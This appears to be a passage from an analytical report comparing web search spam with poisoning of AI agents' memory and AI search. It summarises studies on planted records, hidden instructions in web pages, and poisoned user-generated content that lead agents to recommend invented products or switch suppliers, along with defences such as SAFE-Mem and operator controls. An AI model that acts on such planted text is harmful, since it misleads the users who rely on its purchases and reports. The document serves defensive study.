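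The gate also does not change ranking. It works at what *The Price of Safety* (2026) calls act time, just before a memory affects a decision, so a false record can still rank first and the true one can drop off the list. Louck's guarantee excludes ordinary answers, so untrusted records can still influence them. If the manager asks about toner, the agent may reply that Alder has stopped selling it, and the manager may then approve an order from Birch. The gate would accept that approval because it came from the user and applied to that order. Showing the claim's origin beside the answer would give the manager a reason to check first.

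### Different uses for the same claim

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested Louck's defence on answers, using four language models and the attack cases from MPBench. Attacks succeeded at most 2.7% of the time, but the agents recalled only 2.0% to 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked them to remember, compared with 71.5% to 79.5% without a defence. This suggests that a rule strict enough for payments is too strict for remembering things. It doesn't show that the defence fails at its own task, because Louck designed it for actions.

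The SAFE-Mem system limits what an agent may use each claim for. It ranks uses by how much they bind the agent. From least to most binding, they are reporting what somebody said, stating a fact about someone, applying a preference, following a rule and granting a permission. Each claim gets one level based on what it is about and another for the highest level its source can establish. The agent can use the claim only up to the lower of the two. Each claim also has a scope, so the agent cannot treat one person's preference as another's.

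Text from a web page can establish only what the page says. The agent can report Birch's claim if the manager asks what suppliers have been saying about Alder. But when the manager asks which supplier the office prefers, SAFE-Mem excludes the claim before ranking, however similar it is to the question, so better wording can't make up for a planted record's low authority.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Recall of what users asked the agent to keep |
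|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% |
| Louck's origin binding | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% |

The recall comparison somewhat favours SAFE-Mem, which gave the models four claims and four passages of original text, while the other defences gave them four facts. SAFE-Mem also has a rule that raises a claim's authority when a user asks the agent to keep it, which is the situation this measure tests. It relies on a language model to classify what kind of use each question calls for, and an error could admit a claim that should have stayed out. The model receives only the question, so a planted record can't influence the classification.

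These labels don't show whether a claim is true. If Alder emails the office that it has stopped selling toner, SAFE-Mem treats the email like any other outside document, and the agent can report the news only as a claim made in the email. The manager would still have to call Alder to find out whether it is true.

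## Enforcement: advantages that search companies had and a memory's operator may lack

Search companies always used more than the scoring rule to fight spam. They could compare pages across the whole web, study millions of searches, penalize a site by hand and change the rule without notice. The person or company that runs an agent's memory (its operator) has few of these advantages by default. But unlike a search company dealing with the web, an operator controls the store and often knows who writes to it.

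### What search companies had besides a formula

Search companies had a copy of the web, so they could see what normal pages looked like. Spirin and Han cite a study in which 70% of pages under .biz were spam, compared with 20% under .com, so a page's address alone gave some evidence of whether it was spam. They also describe a method that removes the text from pages and compares only the layouts. This groups pages that the same script produced, even if their words differ.

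A search company can use its logs to find the queries for which spam is profitable. One team that Spirin and Han describe looked for cloaking among the 5,000 most popular queries and the 5,000 that earned the most from advertising. For each query, the team compared the pages that the top 200 results served to a crawler with those they served to a user. The two lists of queries overlapped by only 17%. Choosing queries this way requires data on both searches and advertising income.

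Search companies could also have people review a site. Under its site reputation policy, Google acts against outside content that a site hosts mainly so that the content can benefit from the site's ranking. One of its examples is an unsigned article, copied from elsewhere, that appears in a well-known business publication and links to a marketplace for CBD oil. Reviewers check whether the content's design, quality and authorship match the rest of the site, and they can impose a manual action, which lowers the pages in results or removes them. Google says such reviews are rare. It notifies the site of a manual action, the site can ask for reconsideration, and eligible sites can then seek mediation. In the European Economic Area, manual actions under this policy have no effect. Google may instead rank the section containing the content separately from the rest of the site.

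Google kept its ranking formula secret and changed it over time. Its Panda update of February 2011 lowered the ranking of sites with thin or copied content, and its Penguin update of April 2012 targeted link schemes and keyword stuffing. A site could lose much of its traffic after an update even if its content had not changed. Google still makes such updates, including to SpamBrain, its AI-based spam-prevention system. A site that stops breaking the rules may wait months for the automated systems to detect the change.

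Spammers also had to spend money and time. Farooq (2019), in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, explains that some search engines favoured older domains because spam pages seldom stay up for long. A spammer therefore had to wait or buy an expired domain. These costs were already falling when Spirin and Han wrote in their survey that running a link farm had become dozens of times cheaper.

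Finally, people read the search engine's results. When researchers ranked 100 million pages by PageRank, 11 of the top 20 were pornographic sites. Anyone looking for something else would skip those or could easily switch to another search engine. Readers were worse at finding pages that had been ranked too low. For 85% of queries, they requested only the first page of results, and they clicked only the first three to five links.

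### Three kinds of memory

How much of this an operator can reproduce depends on where the memory is stored and who writes to it. The office could keep its memory on its own computer, where nobody else sees it. A company could host it alongside the memories of thousands of other customers. Or several agents could share it, for example the office's purchasing and accounting agents and those of a few regular suppliers, including Birch.

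| Search companies had | Private memory on one device | Hosted service with many customers | Memory shared by several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view of the whole web | No, only the office's own records | Partly, if privacy rules allow comparisons between customers | No, only what these agents wrote |
| Behaviour data from many users | The manager's occasional corrections | Corrections from many customers, some possibly fake | The choices of a few agents, some with an interest in the outcome |
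| Reviewers and penalties | The manager, if there is time | Staff who can block a writer for every customer | An administrator who can suspend an agent |
| A secret, changing formula | Weak if the software is public | Possible, but attackers can open accounts and experiment | Weak, because each agent sees its own search results |
| Costs to the spammer | Almost none for a sentence on a web page | Almost none at first, higher after a block | Whatever it takes to gain admission |
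| Readers who skip bad results | Few people see the records | Few people see the records | Often another agent is the only reader |

A hosted memory service comes closest to a search company because it can look for the same wording across its customers' memories. Spirin and Han explain how researchers found duplicate web pages by comparing fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from a page's phrases. A host could compare fingerprints of records in the same way, so its staff would not have to read everyone's notes.

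This protects privacy only partly, because anyone holding the fingerprints can compute one for a guessed sentence and look for a match. Birch could also have a language model reword its claim about Alder for each customer, so that the fingerprints wouldn't match. Genuine news would produce matches too, so a match justifies checking a claim but not deleting it.

Secrecy protects a memory system less than it protected web search engines. An attacker can install a copy of any memory system whose code is public and practice attacks on it. Even perfect secrecy would deny an attacker only the gain from that practice, which was at most about 31% in the MemoryDojo experiments. Karunanidhi's false records caused damage without any practice.

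The administrator of a shared memory could at least slow rehearsal by limiting how often Birch's agent searches for its own records. Google's spam policy similarly forbids automated queries that check rankings.

The loss of human readers is the hardest to repair. Suppose the purchasing agent stores a note that Birch is now the office's supplier, and the accounting agent later finds the note and pays Birch's invoice. On the web, a person could have asked at each of those steps what had happened to Alder.

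### What a memory's operator has instead

Google can lower a page's rank, but it cannot edit the page or stop its owner from publishing another. The operator of an agent's memory, by contrast, can refuse a record, hold it for review or remove it later.

A record is harder to remove once the agent has acted on it. Suppose the agent stored Birch's claim about Alder, ordered toner from Birch, saved a note about the order and then summarized its notes as "the office buys toner from Birch". Deleting the first record leaves the other two and doesn't undo the purchase. The memory would need to track which records it derived from which, so that removing one flags those derived from it. It should then keep the note about the order, because the order really happened and the accounts need it, but delete the summary.

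The office also knows who some of its writers are. A supplier's agent that has to log in can be identified, and the supplier may have existing business to lose. Suppose Birch already sells the office paper at a profit of $2,000 a year, and a manipulated toner order would bring it another $50. If the office drops every supplier it catches cheating, manipulation becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds 50/2,000, or 2.5%. The threat doesn't deter a company that has no sales to the office, which is closer to the position of a web spammer with a cheap domain. A login also doesn't help with text the agent finds on the open web, where the memory may record only the page's address.

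A small collection allows checks that would be impractical on the web. In a memory of 250 records, finding everything a new record might contradict takes at most 250 comparisons, and checking every pair takes 31,125. The operator can also run a careful check once, when the memory stores a record, instead of each time the agent queries the memory. Comparing records still cannot catch a false fact if no other record mentions it.

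The last advantage is that the memory serves one owner. A search company has to balance the interests of readers and site owners, so Google offers notices, reconsideration and mediation. The office doesn't owe Birch a place in its agent's memory, and the office also knows in advance which questions matter most to it.

An operator could use that knowledge to test the ranking. The manager would write down a few dozen important questions and mark the record that should answer each one. The system would run the questions after every batch of new records and raise an alarm if a marked record dropped out of the top-*k*. The alarm would catch the mention-count attack, for example. None of the studies discussed so far tests this method. It would protect only the questions on the list, and a genuine change of supplier would also set off the alarm. Companies that share a memory would first have to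 agree on the answers.

### When writers respond to the ranking

A new ranking rule also changes what people write. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) treats search as a game among publishers. Each publisher decides what its page will cover, the search engine ranks the pages, and publishers who dislike the result rewrite their pages. Because the formula is secret, the top-ranked pages are the best clue to what ranks well, so publishers copy them. Theory predicts this copying, and students did it when researchers had them compete for rankings. Secrecy can therefore help spread false news, because publishers may imitate a page containing it if that page reaches the top.

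The usual principle of search is to rank documents by the estimated probability that they are relevant. Under some mild conditions, this serves readers best when the collection is fixed. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that it can be worse than other rules once authors change their documents to rank higher. In their example, a publisher deletes the unique sections of a page because they dilute the part that competes for popular searches.

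An invented example shows how readers can lose. Suppose 100 people search each day, 70 for toner prices and 30 for ways to recycle cartridges. Two publishers have one page each and want as many visits as possible. A page about one subject is worth 1 to a reader who searched for it, and a page that covers both is worth 0.9 to a reader who searched for either. The first publisher covers only prices, and the second starts by covering both subjects.

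| Ranking rule | What the second page covers | Its visits | Total value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant page first | Both subjects | 30 | 97 |
| Most relevant page first | Prices only | 35 | 70 |
| As above, but the mixed page comes first in 10% of price searches | Both subjects | 37 | 96.3 |

Under the first rule, the mixed page loses every price search to the specialized page and gets only the 30 recycling searches. If its publisher cuts the recycling section, the two pages tie for first place and split the 70 price searches, so the publisher gets 35 visits instead of 30. The 30 people who wanted to recycle cartridges then find nothing. With a little randomness in the ranking, the mixed page gets enough price searches that keeping the section brings more than the 35 visits the publisher would get by cutting it.

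Ben Basat and colleagues compare rules by their price of anarchy, which is the highest total value that readers could get divided by the total they get in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no publisher gains by changing its page if the others keep theirs the same. In the example, readers could get 100 if each publisher covered one subject, but they end up with 70 under the relevance rule, so the price of anarchy is about 1.43.

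Randomness helps only in some cases. If every page covers one subject and all publishers write equally well, ranking by relevance is the best rule in the model. The model assumes that the search engine has access to each page's true relevance, and most of the analysis covers only two publishers.

Publishers competing for rank may never stop rewriting their pages. *The Search for Stability* (2023) describes a game between two publishers in which relevance ranking gives one of them a reason to change its page in every situation. But *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) uses a different model, in which publishers who keep improving their pages eventually stop changing them.

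Agent memory fits these models only partly. A publisher can look up its own rank, while a supplier usually learns only whether it got the order. The harm also differs. Ranking by relevance hurts web readers by making the collection less varied, but an office that needs to know where it buys toner wants one correct answer. A selector that sometimes promoted a weaker match for variety could push that answer out.

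### When all the sellers manipulate one model

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) published pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot for recommendations. Hidden instructions raised a fake camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands.

They then set four products against one another and varied how many of the pages contained such instructions. They report that a seller gained by adding instructions, whatever the others did. But as more sellers did so, all of them got fewer recommendations than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everybody worse off. When Claude 3 Opus read several manipulated pages, it often recommended nothing.

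In a similar test, models chose among news plugins. Claude 3 Opus preferred a neutral plugin that collected news from several sources, until one competitor manipulated its own description. When several competitors did this, the model went back to the neutral plugin or chose none.

These models date from 2024, and Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem, so the rates are out of date. The incentive to manipulate remains wherever manipulation works. If Birch and a third supplier both plant instructions, the office's agent may refuse to order from anyone, and Alder then loses a sale though it did nothing wrong.

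Penalties could remove the incentive, but they have to fall on whoever planted the text. Nestaas and colleagues also put instructions on one page to promote an invented newspaper on another page. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, compared with 95–100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page with the instructions. If the office dropped every supplier favoured by planted text, Birch could get rid of Alder by planting text in Alder's favour. The operator therefore needs evidence of who wrote the text, not only of who gained from it.

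### AI search on the live web in 2026

In May 2026, Google extended its spam policies to AI-generated answers but added no new sanctions. Google can still rank a site lower or remove it from results. It also "strongly warns" against manipulating mentions for AI, according to a headline in Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026).

Older forms of spam already do badly against AI search engines. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, collected 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a query and a spam site from Google's top 50 results for that query. The sites used keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection, or promotions mixed into copied text. They then ran each query three times on each of nine AI search engines. The engines kept the spam site out of their final references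 99.78% of the time.

Much of this happened by accident. ChatGPT did not search the web for 75.8% of the queries, and in most of those cases it had misclassified the query as a statement. Many AI search engines also reword the user's query before searching. When Chen and colleagues entered the reworded queries into Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam site. The spammers had tuned their pages to exact phrases on one search engine, so the 99.78% is mainly evidence that the old attacks do not transfer, not that the new systems can recognize spam.

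Attacks designed for AI search did better. Chen and colleagues built 450 websites promoting invented brands, with 50 sites for each of seven new tactics and two comparison groups. They then asked AI search systems for product recommendations from those sites only. If the tactics made no difference, each of the nine groups would have received about 11% of the places in the retrieved results. On Perplexity, unmodified sites received 7.3%, sites stuffed with likely rewordings of the query received 19.8%, and sites with paragraphs half as long received 28.1%. On Perplexica, an open-source system, stuffed sites received only 7.6%, while unmodified sites received 20.3%. Both experiments used models from 2024 for several of the systems, including GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT.

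Most of the AI search engines also favoured well-known sites more than Google did. This keeps out many spam domains, but well-known sites often let strangers post on them.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this weakness in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia supplied 17–23% of the pages retrieved, and the agents kept retrieving the same few pages for different questions on a topic.

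For each topic, the researchers took the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. They made this change in the search results before the agent received them, so nothing false appeared on the real web.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Recommendation in the report, all runs | Recommendation in the report, runs that retrieved the page |
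|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The range in the last column, 38–51%, is the share of reports that named the invented product when the agent had retrieved the page. Across all runs, the share was 22–37%. The paper's abstract instead describes the 38–51% range as the share of reports that cited the planted content.

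The agents saw only search excerpts of about 25 words, so 13 extra words were prominent. But when the researchers supplied entire Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, the recommendation still appeared in 30–53% of the reports from runs that retrieved an altered thread. The rate also varied by subject. In runs that retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%.

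The defences either cost something or failed:

- **Blocking eight user-written sites.** This removes the attack on those sites, and Co-STORM's reports lost only 0.04 points on a five-point quality scale. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the scale would register the loss of first-hand experience. Co-STORM also read fewer pages, 10.2 per question instead of 12.5, because it did not search for replacements.
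- **Having a language model check each excerpt.** Checking only user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33–61%. They estimated the cost but not how many planted texts the model would catch.
- **Looking for unnatural text.** The planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter for odd wording would discard genuine comments and keep the advertisement.
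- **Looking for unusual reports.** A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. This comparison is weak, because the clean reports answered different questions. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline.

Site penalties are poorly suited to this attack, since Google can hardly remove Reddit because Birch praises itself in a comment there. The site's moderators are best placed to act. After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported similar attempts and changed their practices. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the resulting reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

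Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that, in an experiment on the real web, researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

### When the page has become a memory

These studies measured AI answers based on fresh web searches, and not all of the results apply to stored memory. The 57–76% retrieval rates depend on which pages Google returns for a topic. With a memory, an attacker must instead get the agent to store the content, and the difficulty of doing so varied greatly between agents in the MPBench tests.

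The 38–51% range is more informative because it describes what models do with planted text once they have it. But getting an invented restaurant into a report alongside five real ones is easier than displacing Alder when a purchasing agent has to pick a single supplier.

Rewording a query probably protects an agent's memory less than it protects a search engine. A spam page tuned to an exact phrase ranks lower when the query is worded differently. A memory that compares embeddings would treat two wordings of the toner question almost alike, so Birch's sentence would match both. The finding about fluent text should still apply to memory, since it concerns the text and not the search engine.

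Corrections on the web don't change what an agent has already stored. If moderators delete Birch's comment, or Google removes Birch's site, later searches no longer find the claim, but an agent that read it last week still has a note of it. An operator could have the agent revisit the source page before relying on the note for an order. A missing page wouldn't prove the claim false, since pages disappear for many innocent reasons, but it would be a good reason to ask Alder.
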